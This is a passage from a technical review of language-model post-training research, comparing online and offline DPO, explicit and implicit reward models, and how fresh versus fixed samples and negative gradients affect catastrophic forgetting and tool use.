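Both theorems require training to reach the exact optimum, and one pass of DPO doesn't, since a second pass still helped. Swamy and colleagues reply that optimisation is equally imperfect in both arms and so is unlikely to explain the gap. But two runs with the same number of steps can end at different distances from their optima if they train on different pairs. The data-processing inequality doesn't settle the question, because it limits only how much information the data contain. A short training run may extract only part of that information, and some ways of presenting the data may make more of it usable.

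### Regularisation and easier optimisation

One existing explanation for the gap between online and offline DPO is that offline DPO can't keep the policy close to the reference. The KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so a fixed dataset can control it only if the dataset covers whatever the policy might write. Swamy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it. They also point out that their online and offline runs use the same regulariser. This second argument is weak because, under the existing explanation, the same regulariser restrains a policy less when the policy didn't write the responses.

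Fresh samples might also make optimisation easier, even if they are redundant. Swamy and colleagues compare them to extra filled-in squares in a Sudoku, which make it easier to solve even when the original squares already determine the answer. They tested this by generating more pairs from the posts used in the supervised stage, nearly tripling the online training set. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

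This shows that more samples from the starting policy add almost nothing once each of the original prompts has 25, but it doesn't show that the first batch was useless. The extra samples were no fresher than the originals because they came from the same policy, and training on them moved the model still further from that policy.

Swamy and colleagues offer only an argument against Tang and colleagues' conclusion that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. The argument is that, given the reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without drawing any samples. But nobody can do this for a real language model, and the argument does not explain Tang and colleagues' shuffling result.

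### When the starting policy wrote all the pairs

Developers often train reward models on a broader mix of data than they use for policies, so perhaps reward models benefit more from variety. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset in which the 1.4-billion-parameter starting policy wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o picked the winners. If variety explained the gap, the gap should have shrunk with this dataset.

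| Training on the narrow dataset | Win rate |
|---|---|
| **Offline DPO** | 56.8% |
| **Online DPO from the supervised model** | 58.8% |
| **Online DPO from the offline DPO model** | 65.2% |

This is the study's most useful experiment on sampling. The offline policy and the online policy that began from the supervised model both trained on summaries from the starting policy. They differed only in the labeller and in whether each pair was two samples or the extremes of 25. The gap fell from 6.4 points to 2.0, which is about one standard error. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the online round did little more than relabel the same policy's samples.

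It also suggests that much of the original six-point gap came from training on other policies' responses. But the labels also changed. GPT-4o was now both the labeller and the judge, which could have raised offline DPO's win rate regardless of who wrote the summaries.

The further round of training, which started from the offline DPO model, gained 8.4 points. By then the policy had moved away from its starting point, so the original data no longer matched it, but the new samples did. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' evidence that data need refreshing as the policy changes.

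However, the further round also added training and replaced the reference policy with the DPO model, which let the policy drift further from the original. On the human-labelled data, extra training alone added only 2.5 points. The narrow dataset has no such control, and neither dataset has a second offline pass with an updated reference policy, which would show how much of the 8.4 points came from the samples.

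### Reward models and policies as judges

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also score responses by how much training has raised their probability. Used this way, it is called an *implicit* reward model, whereas an *explicit* reward model outputs a score directly. If explicit models score unfamiliar responses more accurately, online training could benefit from using one to label preferences.

Swamy and colleagues trained both kinds from the same checkpoint on the same pairs, along with an implicit model that had no reference policy. They measured the likelihood each gave to held-out human choices, where guessing scores 0.5:

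| Reward model | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| **Implicit, no reference policy** | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| **Implicit, from DPO** | 0.526 | 0.545 |

Likelihood depends on confidence as well as ranking, so a model that ranks every pair correctly by a tiny margin would still score close to 0.5. A second test used only ranking, with each reward model picking the best of up to 25 summaries. For large enough sets, the three models finished in the same order as they did on likelihood. Tuning may still have contributed to the differences, because the explicit model trained with ten times the learning rate and half the batch size.

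The explicit model's advantage is therefore a plausible source of online gains, separate from the freshness of the samples. Swamy and colleagues did not reject this explanation but considered it incomplete, because it does not account for why one model should learn more than another from the same pairs.

### Judging as an easier problem than writing

Swamy et al. answer that many tasks have a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that checking a response is easier than producing a good one. A neural network tends to need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one. If a simple function describes what makes a summary good, the reward model can learn it from relatively little data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, whereas offline training searches all policies.

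This may seem to contradict the theorems, which treat rewards and policies as interchangeable. They are, but converting one into the other is much harder in one direction. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token before it knows the rest. In the idealised setting without a reference policy, the logit for a next token is, up to a constant,

$$\log\sum_{\text{completions } y}e^{r(x,y)},$$

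where the sum runs over every response that could follow from that token. Fitting a policy directly to preferences therefore means learning a summary of all possible continuations. Theorem 3.1 adds that if offline training could somehow restrict itself to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, it would find the same policy as online training, provided the model can represent those policies.

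Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did about as well as a 6.9-billion one, even on summaries from a 6.9-billion policy, but enlarging the policy did help. This suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them.

They then looked for tasks where the gap should disappear. One was writing two-word summaries, which need little planning. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and a further online round won 23.2%, a much smaller gain than before. The other task rewarded summaries for matching the wording of a hidden human-written reference, as measured by ROUGE-L. A perfect judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The online round scored 0.352, against 0.354 for offline DPO and 0.358 after a second offline pass.

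Both results fit the explanation, but they also fit simpler ones. At a temperature of 0.1, 25 samples of a two-word summary probably include many duplicates, which leaves little difference between the best and the worst. In the ROUGE-L task, a reward model without access to the reference will score outputs inaccurately, and under almost any explanation, inaccurate scores make online training less useful.

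The online advantage stayed at roughly 10–12 points as Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference dataset. They expected it to vanish with unlimited data, since enough pairs would eventually determine the right policy directly, so they infer that the full dataset is still far too small for the gap to close. That is possible, but a constant gap is equally what one would expect if the advantage didn't depend on the amount of data.

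### Replies and later tests

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the idea that implicit reward models score responses poorly because they must also learn to generate them. They prove that an implicit model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta=3\beta$, that factor is about 20, so a policy that was right once in a billion attempts would then be right at most about once in 50 million.

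Swamy et al. tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. An implicit reward model based on Pythia-1B distinguished correct from incorrect cycles with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but it couldn't generate any correct cycles.

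Razin and colleagues argue that implicit reward models are usually weaker than explicit ones because they rely on particular words. In tests with six language models, implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones when the responses were paraphrased or translated, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. This is another reason to label fresh samples with an explicit model, since a policy's samples often contain familiar content in new words.

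The cycle experiment undermines part of Swamy and colleagues' account, because a model can evidently learn to rank responses without learning to produce them, but it leaves their claim about policies largely intact. A model that recognises cycles but can't write one is useless as a policy, however well it ranks responses. Offline training would fail in this way if generation were the harder problem. Online training wouldn't help either, because 25 samples from this policy would contain no correct answer to reward.

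Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, question the assumption that models can represent the ideal reward and policy. They prove that, with unlimited data, training on a learned reward does at least as well as DPO if only the policy model is too limited, and DPO does at least as well as training on a learned reward if only the reward model is too limited. When both models are limited in the same way, the two methods perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform both. That case resembles Swamy and colleagues' set-up, except that online DPO here gets true preference labels for its fresh samples, so the result can't explain a gain from relabelling with a learned model.

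The paper's result for limited data is more relevant. Suppose a reward could depend on $d$ features of a response but depends on only $k$ of them. In its example, DPO's estimation error after $n$ comparisons is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce the error to about $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the second quantity is roughly 14 times smaller than the first, ignoring constants. So a simple reward can take less data to learn directly than through a policy, though the proof uses an estimator designed to look for sparse solutions, and ordinary reward-model training does not use one.

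The most direct test of the reward model's contribution holds the responses fixed and changes only the labels. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on single-turn conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their method, DP3O, trains an explicit reward model on the pairs, then trains the policy on the same pairs with no fresh samples. The policy's DPO loss uses targets that combine the original labels with the reward model's estimated probabilities, so a near-tie isn't treated as a clear preference.

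Offline DPO won 63.3% of comparisons, DP3O 68.0%, and three rounds of online DPO 72.7%, averaged over two opponents. Better labels alone recovered about half of online DPO's advantage over offline DPO. Softening every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO, so the reward model's judgement of individual pairs seems to matter. The remaining half could come from the fresh samples, but the online runs also chose the most and least preferred of eight responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

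Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the preference data. With 30% of the labels reversed, online DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%, but DP3O beat both with 59.6%. With 45% reversed, offline DPO fell to 37.6% and online DPO to 11.3%, losing most comparisons even with its own starting model. Each online round trained on pairs that an unreliable reward model had chosen, and the policy got worse. Online DPO can also lose its advantage for reasons other than bad labels. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO with an external reward model improved on the baseline in Danish, while online DPO with the same reward model barely did.

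## Shenfeld et al. (2025): all four combinations, measured by forgetting

Tang and colleagues crossed fresh and fixed samples with IPO and Best-of-2, and judged the policies by win rate. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, crossed the same two factors but measured *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of older abilities while a model learns something new. They labeled answers by correctness instead of human preference, so the results apply to preference fine-tuning only by analogy.

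### Four ways to learn chemistry

All four runs train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions from a benchmark called SciKnowEval:

| | With a push-down term | Without a push-down term |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh samples** | GRPO | 1–0 REINFORCE, which gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0 |
| **Fixed data** | SimPO, which pairs GPT-4o's correct answers with wrong answers from an external model | Supervised training on GPT-4o's correct answers |

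SimPO is a contrastive loss like DPO, but without a reference policy. In the version that Shenfeld and colleagues print, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-1\big)\big].$$

They chose it because training was too unstable with a simpler loss that raises the likelihood of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones. Neither reinforcement-learning run had a KL penalty.

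Shenfeld et al. measured forgetting by testing each trained model on six unrelated benchmarks, which cover common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and writing code. Low forgetting means little by itself, because a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing. So they trained models with each method under many hyperparameter settings and plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on the benchmarks. They then kept the runs within two points of the best trade-off and fitted a curve to them.

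The two methods that train on fresh samples, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, had nearly the same curve as each other, as did the two that use fixed data, SimPO and supervised training. At the same chemistry accuracy, the fresh-sample methods kept more of the model's older abilities than the fixed-data methods did. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that on-policy data reduces forgetting and that negative gradients make little difference.

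Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain this. The listed settings allow 80 combinations for each fixed-data method and only 10 for reinforcement learning, which should have favoured the fixed-data methods. The learning rates also overlapped.

A benchmark score can fall because a model formats its answers differently after training, even if the answers are still correct. To check for this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94, and a supervised model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. Formatting alone would not explain such a large change in the supervised model's representations.

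### Drift from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the result to how far each method moves the policy. They measure this by the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi_\theta)$ from the starting policy $\pi_0$ to the trained policy $\pi_\theta$, on prompts from the new task. The two fresh-sample methods reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence.

Shenfeld et al. studied the link between drift, measured by KL divergence, and forgetting mainly in a toy problem. A small network learns to classify pictures of clothes and identify whether handwritten digits are even or odd, then trains further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counts as a correct answer, so there are many ways to be correct. When they plotted the network's forgetting of clothes against its drift on digits, runs with different methods and labels fell on a single curve, with an $R^2$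 of 0.96. Changes in the network's weights or activations predicted forgetting less well, with an $R^2$ of at most 0.58. On the language models, the fit between KL and forgetting was weaker than in the toy problem, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

For a more direct test, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which always-correct labels would move the network least in the toy problem, then trained a network on them with ordinary supervised learning. This network forgot less than the ones trained with reinforcement learning, although it used fixed labels and a positive-only loss. In another run, supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Fresh sampling therefore seems to be one way to keep drift small, and well-chosen fixed data can do the same.

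Why would fresh samples keep drift small? Suppose the starting model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.3, another correct answer 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.6. There are many ways to become 99% accurate, and they require different amounts of drift, here measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_0)$:

| How the policy changes | Common correct answer | Rarer correct answer | Wrong answer | KL from the start |
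|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the ratio between the correct answers** | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| **REINFORCE in very small steps** | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| **Imitates a model that always gives the rarer answer** | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.23 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy ends up at the first row if it repeatedly samples answers, discards the wrong ones and fits the rest almost perfectly. They present this as a result about policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE. But REINFORCE takes only a small step on each batch. In the simple model with one logit per response, that step favours whichever correct answer is already more common, so the policy drifts further than necessary, though still much less than a policy that imitates unfamiliar answers.

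The theorem also concerns a different direction of the KL divergence from the one that best predicted forgetting. This difference matters less because the theorem's direction predicted forgetting almost as well on the toy problem, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) separates the drift that a gain in accuracy requires from the drift that it doesn't. If a model's success rate rises from 40% to 80%, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi_\theta)$ must be at least

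$$0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.8}+0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.2}\approx 0.38.$$

Anything beyond this comes from changes in the relative probabilities among the correct answers or among the wrong ones. The paper applies this to on-policy self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own samples, guided by a copy of itself that has extra information. If the copy gives high probability to different answers than the starting model does, the policy drifts more than necessary, even though every sample comes from the current policy. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that more drift means more forgetting.

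That assumption may not always hold. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, models that drifted further forgot more, but on another the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six data points, so these results are only weak evidence against a general link.

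### Do negative examples prevent forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues say that Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, credit negative examples with reducing forgetting, and they present their four-way test as evidence against that claim. Lai and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation. They credit the way reinforcement learning scales its updates and, in the version published at ICML 2026, its tendency to learn only from questions that the model can sometimes answer.

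In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, on seven tasks in turn. They measured forgetting as the average drop from each task's best accuracy to its final accuracy. The drop was 10.4 points with supervised training and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, the supervised model fell from 52.1% to 40.1%, while the GRPO model rose to 54.2%.

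Removing GRPO's KL penalty barely changed its average accuracy across the tasks, although training became unstable and needed several restarts. Removing its step-by-step reasoning also made little difference. These results are useful because either feature could plausibly have explained why GRPO forgot less.

The gap between supervised training and GRPO is harder to interpret. Supervised training used ten times the learning rate, and Lai and colleagues ran each method only once. Supervised training also learned some tasks much better. On questions about medical images, it rose from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO reached only 41.3%. Some of its extra forgetting may have come from learning more.

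All three of their reinforcement-learning methods subtract a baseline and so push some answers down, and no run removes the wrong answers. The experiments therefore can't show whether negative examples prevent forgetting, but their theory gives a reason why they might. It estimates the damage to older abilities from the squared weight on each sampled answer. If a policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the mean squared weight is $p(1-p)$ when the baseline is the policy's average reward, and $p$ when there is no baseline. At $p=0.9$, these are 0.09 and 0.9, so removing the baseline should make updates on easy questions much more disruptive.

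Shenfeld and colleagues' 1–0 REINFORCE run counts against this argument, because it has no baseline yet forgot about as little as GRPO. The argument also doesn't fit GRPO as Lai and colleagues define it. Their GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its mean squared weight is 1 whenever some answers are right and others wrong. RLOO doesn't do this division, yet it forgot 2.1 points, almost the same as GRPO.

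The newer explanation starts from the fact that GRPO gets no signal from a question if every sampled answer is wrong, while supervised training has to fit an answer to every question, including those far beyond the model's ability. Lai and colleagues tested this by discarding the questions that the model never answered correctly. GRPO then forgot 4.5 points, more than it did with all the data. In a smaller test with two tasks, it forgot 0.3 to 0.8 points less on the filtered questions than on a random selection of the same size. The benefit of filtering is therefore uncertain, and 1–0 REINFORCE also skips questions with no correct sampled answer, without using any negative examples.

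### Training on a model's own answers

GPT-4o wrote the correct answers for both of Shenfeld and colleagues' fixed-data runs, so the models in those runs might have forgotten more simply because the answers were unfamiliar. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows how this can happen in a simple classifier. Although every demonstration is correct, learning the style of one task's demonstrations shifts the boundary the classifier uses for older tasks.

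Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, separated the effect of which model wrote the answers from the effect of how recently they were sampled. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. Their "Self-SFT" method samples five answers to each prompt from the starting model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. Ordinary supervised training used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

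The average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points, was as follows for the two smallest models. A negative number means the model improved.

| Model and new task | Fixed answers from Llama 70B | Fixed answers from the starting model | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 1B, instructions** | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| **Llama 1B, knowledge** | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| **Llama 1B, arithmetic** | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
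| **Qwen 1.5B, instructions** | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| **Qwen 1.5B, knowledge** | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| **Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic** | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Averaged over the six rows, the models lost about 21 points with the larger model's answers, 17 with their own and less than 1 with GRPO. Unfamiliar writing clearly did harm when the task was instruction following, but models also forgot a lot when they trained on their own answers. Self-SFT also used only questions the starting model could sometimes answer, so skipping the unanswerable ones, as Lai and colleagues propose, isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

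This is also a problem for the theory. A policy that perfectly fitted the starting model's correct answers would keep their relative probabilities, as in the first row of the earlier example, and would drift as little as possible. In practice, the Llama model trained on its own answers to instructions had a KL divergence of 52.4, compared with 2.6 for GRPO. The policy probably learned the few answers it saw rather than the distribution they came from. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but Self-SFT then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs.

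Chen and colleagues then had the policy write new answers at the start of each epoch and trained it on the correct ones. This method, Iterative-SFT, matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised training on the new task, with little or no forgetting. It still has no term that lowers the probability of incorrect answers, and it differs from Self-SFT mainly in that the current policy keeps replacing the answers. This comparison is better evidence about sampling than the four-way test, because both methods use the same loss and train the model on its own answers.

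One confound remains in the comparison, because a policy that keeps generating answers also trains on more of them. A control with equally many answers from the starting model would show whether the number of answers matters more than how recently they were generated. Chen and colleagues ran Iterative-SFT on two Qwen models and two tasks, so its result is less widely tested than the basic difference between supervised training and GRPO.

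The samples evidently don't need to be perfectly fresh. An epoch takes roughly a hundred updates or more, so many of the answers in Iterative-SFT were fairly stale. Supervised training on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO, which resembles Best-of-2's good results on Tang and colleagues' shuffled data. Some staleness may still increase forgetting. In *Function-Space Temporal Self-Distillation for Policy Optimization* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 61.3% on five older benchmarks before training on chemistry. Afterwards it averaged 57.1% with GRPO and 59.3% with a version labelled on-policy, and the on-policy version also did better after each of four other tasks.

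### The KL penalty and the advantage estimator

Chen and colleagues also found that removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

They then replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, which in their version has no advantage estimator, the component that scores an answer relative to others. With rewards of 0 and 1, it would have only positive weights. Results for the larger models were:

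| Model and new task | REINFORCE: gain on the new task | REINFORCE: loss on others | GRPO: gain on the new task | GRPO: loss on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B, instructions** | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| **Llama 8B, knowledge** | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| **Llama 8B, arithmetic** | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen 7B, instructions** | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| **Qwen 7B, knowledge** | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
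| **Qwen 7B, arithmetic** | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

REINFORCE forgot almost nothing on four of the six tasks, but it often learned much less than GRPO there, so its low forgetting is not very impressive. On the two instruction tasks, it forgot more than GRPO and learned no more. Supervised training lost 27.8 and 5.6 points on those two tasks, so most of the protection against forgetting remained without the advantage estimator, though the estimator may have provided some of it.

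In these experiments, drift also seems to predict forgetting less reliably than Shenfeld and colleagues suggest. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL drift and forgetting was 0.52 (an $R^2$ of about 0.27 for a linear fit). GRPO always drifted the least on a given task. When Qwen 1.5B learned general knowledge, however, Self-SFT drifted only a third as far as ordinary supervised training but forgot slightly more.

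Chen and colleagues explain differently why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities. They represent the policy as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Mode-covering training takes probability away from the old curve to cover the new data, while mode-seeking training can move the new curve to the new data without changing the old one. If the policy has only one curve, mode-seeking training causes more forgetting than mode-covering training. It also starts to cause forgetting if the new task is far from anything the policy already does.

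*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for mixtures. The target in its proof contains both the old knowledge and the new task, so the best policy keeps both by construction. A correctness reward without a KL penalty doesn't require the policy to keep old knowledge, so the proof doesn't explain why GRPO forgets so little without that penalty.

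### How much the four-way test shows about each factor

The agreement between GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE is close to what the zero-mean identity predicts. Shenfeld and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, with 64 answers per question. On the first pass over a batch, its expected update is 63/64 of the expected update without a baseline. The two methods could differ in noise, and some runs made a second pass over the same answers, but there was little reason to expect a large difference. The result shows that the push-down term is unnecessary in this setting, but not that push-down terms in general have no effect on forgetting.

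On fixed data, where a push-down term could change the expected update, the comparison is between SimPO and supervised training. Like DPO, SimPO almost stops learning from a pair once the correct answer is well ahead, so it is not an offline version of GRPO. With the formula above, a pair whose log-likelihoods differ by 5 gets less than 2% of the maximum weight. Supervised training keeps learning from the same correct answer. This difference in weighting could have hidden an effect of the push-down term.

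Using SimPO also left out the most striking evidence about push-down terms. The plain loss failed on fixed data because it was unstable, while GRPO's push-down term caused no such trouble on fresh samples. Arnal and colleagues saw a comparable failure with stale samples when they gave wrong answers too much weight. SimPO and supervised training look alike partly because the comparison includes only a push-down loss stable enough to train.

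*CapTrack* (2026) suggests that the choice of contrastive loss matters. In preliminary experiments on legal text, its GRPO runs lost about 4% across groups of abilities, comparable to DPO. Unlike SimPO, DPO uses a reference policy, and the paper suggests that GRPO and DPO forget less than supervised training because they stay close to a reference. If so, a fixed-data method with a push-down term can retain about as much as GRPO, and Shenfeld and colleagues' choice of SimPO may have overstated how much training on fixed data causes forgetting.

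The difference between fresh and fixed data in the four-way test is large, but it has several possible causes. The fresh answers came from the current policy, while the fixed ones came from other models. The fresh-sample runs also drew many answers to each question, while supervised training had one. Given the Iterative-SFT result, refreshing the answers is likely an important part of the difference. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly found that, on programming problems, its on-policy method forgot less than supervised training on successful answers from the same self-teacher, although the two methods also used different losses.

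It is unclear how far this result generalises. Shenfeld and colleagues found that GRPO had the same advantage over supervised training on mathematics and tool use, but they tested all four methods only on chemistry, with a single 3-billion-parameter model. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning resists forgetting comes from outdated or overly similar benchmarks. When they trained vision-language models on a more varied sequence of reasoning tasks, standard reinforcement learning still caused severe forgetting.

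## Reinforcement learning runs with the negative samples removed

In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry runs, training only on correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, as long as the answers were sampled from the current model. Other researchers have removed the wrong answers from reinforcement learning and measured how well the model learned its new task. Removing them made almost no difference in some of these experiments, but in one the model lost most of its ability.

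All of these experiments use problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, instead of human preferences. The algebra of fresh and stale samples still applies to preferences, because it doesn't depend on where the rewards come from. The meaning of a push-down carries over less well, because a wrong answer is wrong whatever else is in the batch, whereas the loser of a preference pair may be a good response paired with a better one. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, point out that a learned reward can change sign when the training code subtracts the batch average. Getting one right answer in 256 attempts is also useful when a checker can pick it out, but most preference tasks have no such checker.

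### Tool use without the failed attempts

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with access to a Python tool. The model wrote one response per problem. Generation ran alongside training, so some responses came from slightly older versions of the policy. The loss weighted each response by its reward minus the batch average $\bar R$, which gave failures a negative weight.

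For the ablation, they dropped the failures' terms and changed nothing else. Each success kept its weight of $1-\bar R$, so what remains is REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, apart from the overall scale. Accuracy after 700 updates, in percent, was as follows:

| Training signal | AMC23 | Minerva | AIME25 | Mean | Tool calls per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Successes and failures** | 57.5 | 30.2 | 20.8 | 36.2 | 3.30 |
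| **Successes only** | 12.5 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 0.00 |

The model trained only on successes had stopped calling the tool, but this explains at most part of its drop. Hu and colleagues also ran GRPO, which lowers the probability of failed samples. The GRPO model stopped calling the tool within about 200 updates and still averaged 30.3% at step 600. So penalizing failures doesn't guarantee that a model keeps using its tool, and the positive-only model must have lost something besides tool use.

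Other runs removed only part of the negative gradient. In each failed response, they kept the terms for the tokens where the model had been least certain and deleted the rest. Keeping 90% of the tokens gave the best result, a peak accuracy of 39.4% with 3.72 tool calls per response. With 20%, accuracy peaked at 32.2% and tool calls almost disappeared. With none, it peaked at 13.1%. Because peak accuracy fell steadily as the share of tokens kept dropped from 90% to zero, the positive-only run's poor result is unlikely to be bad luck.

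### Positive-only training that worked

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, used only successes and did well. They started from two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and wanted them to reason more briefly. At each step the current policy answers a batch of questions several times. The training code keeps the answers that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, then raises their likelihood. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the results were:

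| Model | Accuracy | At least one of 16 or 64 attempts correct | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5B, before** | 59.0% | 73.5% | 10,178 |
| **1.5B, after** | 59.9% | 73.6% | 2,186 |
| **7B, before** | 73.3% | 84.6% | 8,199 |
| **7B, after** | 72.8% | 85.7% | 2,454 |

The answers became 70–80% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. However, these models could already solve many of the problems and only had to favour their shorter solutions, while Hu and colleagues' model had to learn to work with a tool. Zhao and colleagues dropped the baseline, arguing that it matters more when a weak model still has to explore.

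One of their other experiments may help explain the collapse in tool use. When they divided each answer's loss by that answer's own length, both accuracy and length fell to nearly zero after about 250 steps. Training became stable when they divided by the length of the longest answer in the batch instead. Hu and colleagues' loss also divides by each answer's own length, including in the positive-only run.

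### How equal expected updates can end so differently

The zero-mean identity, by which a baseline leaves the expected update on fresh samples unchanged, holds only if every response's log-likelihood gradient has the same weight. If the loss divides by the response's length $T$, subtracting a baseline $b$ adds

$$-b\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{1}{T(y)}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]=-b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{1}{T(y)}\right],$$

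which is not zero, because the policy can change how long its responses are. Without the baseline, the policy in effect earns $1/T$ for a correct response, so a short success is worth more than a long one.

Suppose a model answers directly half the time, using 200 tokens and getting 30% right. The other half of the time it uses a tool, which takes 1,000 tokens and gets 60% right. If the model is trained only on successes, the average reward per token is $0.3/200=0.0015$ for a direct answer and $0.6/1000=0.0006$ for using the tool, so training favours the direct answer even though it is half as accurate. Subtracting a baseline of 0.45, the average reward, changes these figures to $-0.15/200=-0.00075$ and $0.15/1000=0.00015$, so training favours the tool.

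This fits both the disappearing tool calls and the collapse that Zhao and colleagues reported. If the positive-only model's reasoning had also become too short, it would explain why that model did so much worse than the GRPO model that had lost its tool. This is still a conjecture about Hu and colleagues' run, but a positive-only run that divides every response's loss by the same number would test it.

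The other explanations look weaker here. Deleting the failures multiplies the expected update by $1-\bar R$, or about 0.57 at a success rate of 43%. But the runs used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a steady factor mostly cancels.

Stale samples usually break the cancellation too, but here each token's term carries an unclipped importance ratio. Hu and colleagues prove that a constant baseline then cancels on average at every point in a saved response, although their proof leaves out the division by length and a filter that discards responses from policies that differ too much from the current one. The few updates of lag alone therefore probably didn't cause the difference between the two runs.

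Sampling noise in finite batches is a more serious possibility. If the policy always solves a prompt and uses two solutions equally often, the expected update is zero. But if five of eight samples use the first solution, positive-only training makes that solution more common, and the next batch will probably contain more of it. Over many batches, the policy can drift to a single solution by chance. When training pushes failures down, the noise tends to spread the policy out instead, because the most frequent wrong answer in a batch gets the strongest push.

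A group baseline, as in GRPO, also stops the drift on solved prompts, because every weight is zero when all the answers to a prompt are correct. Hu and colleagues average their baseline over different prompts, so correct answers keep a positive weight even on prompts the policy always solves. In their runs, only the incorrect answers could counteract the narrowing.

### Accuracy at one attempt and at many

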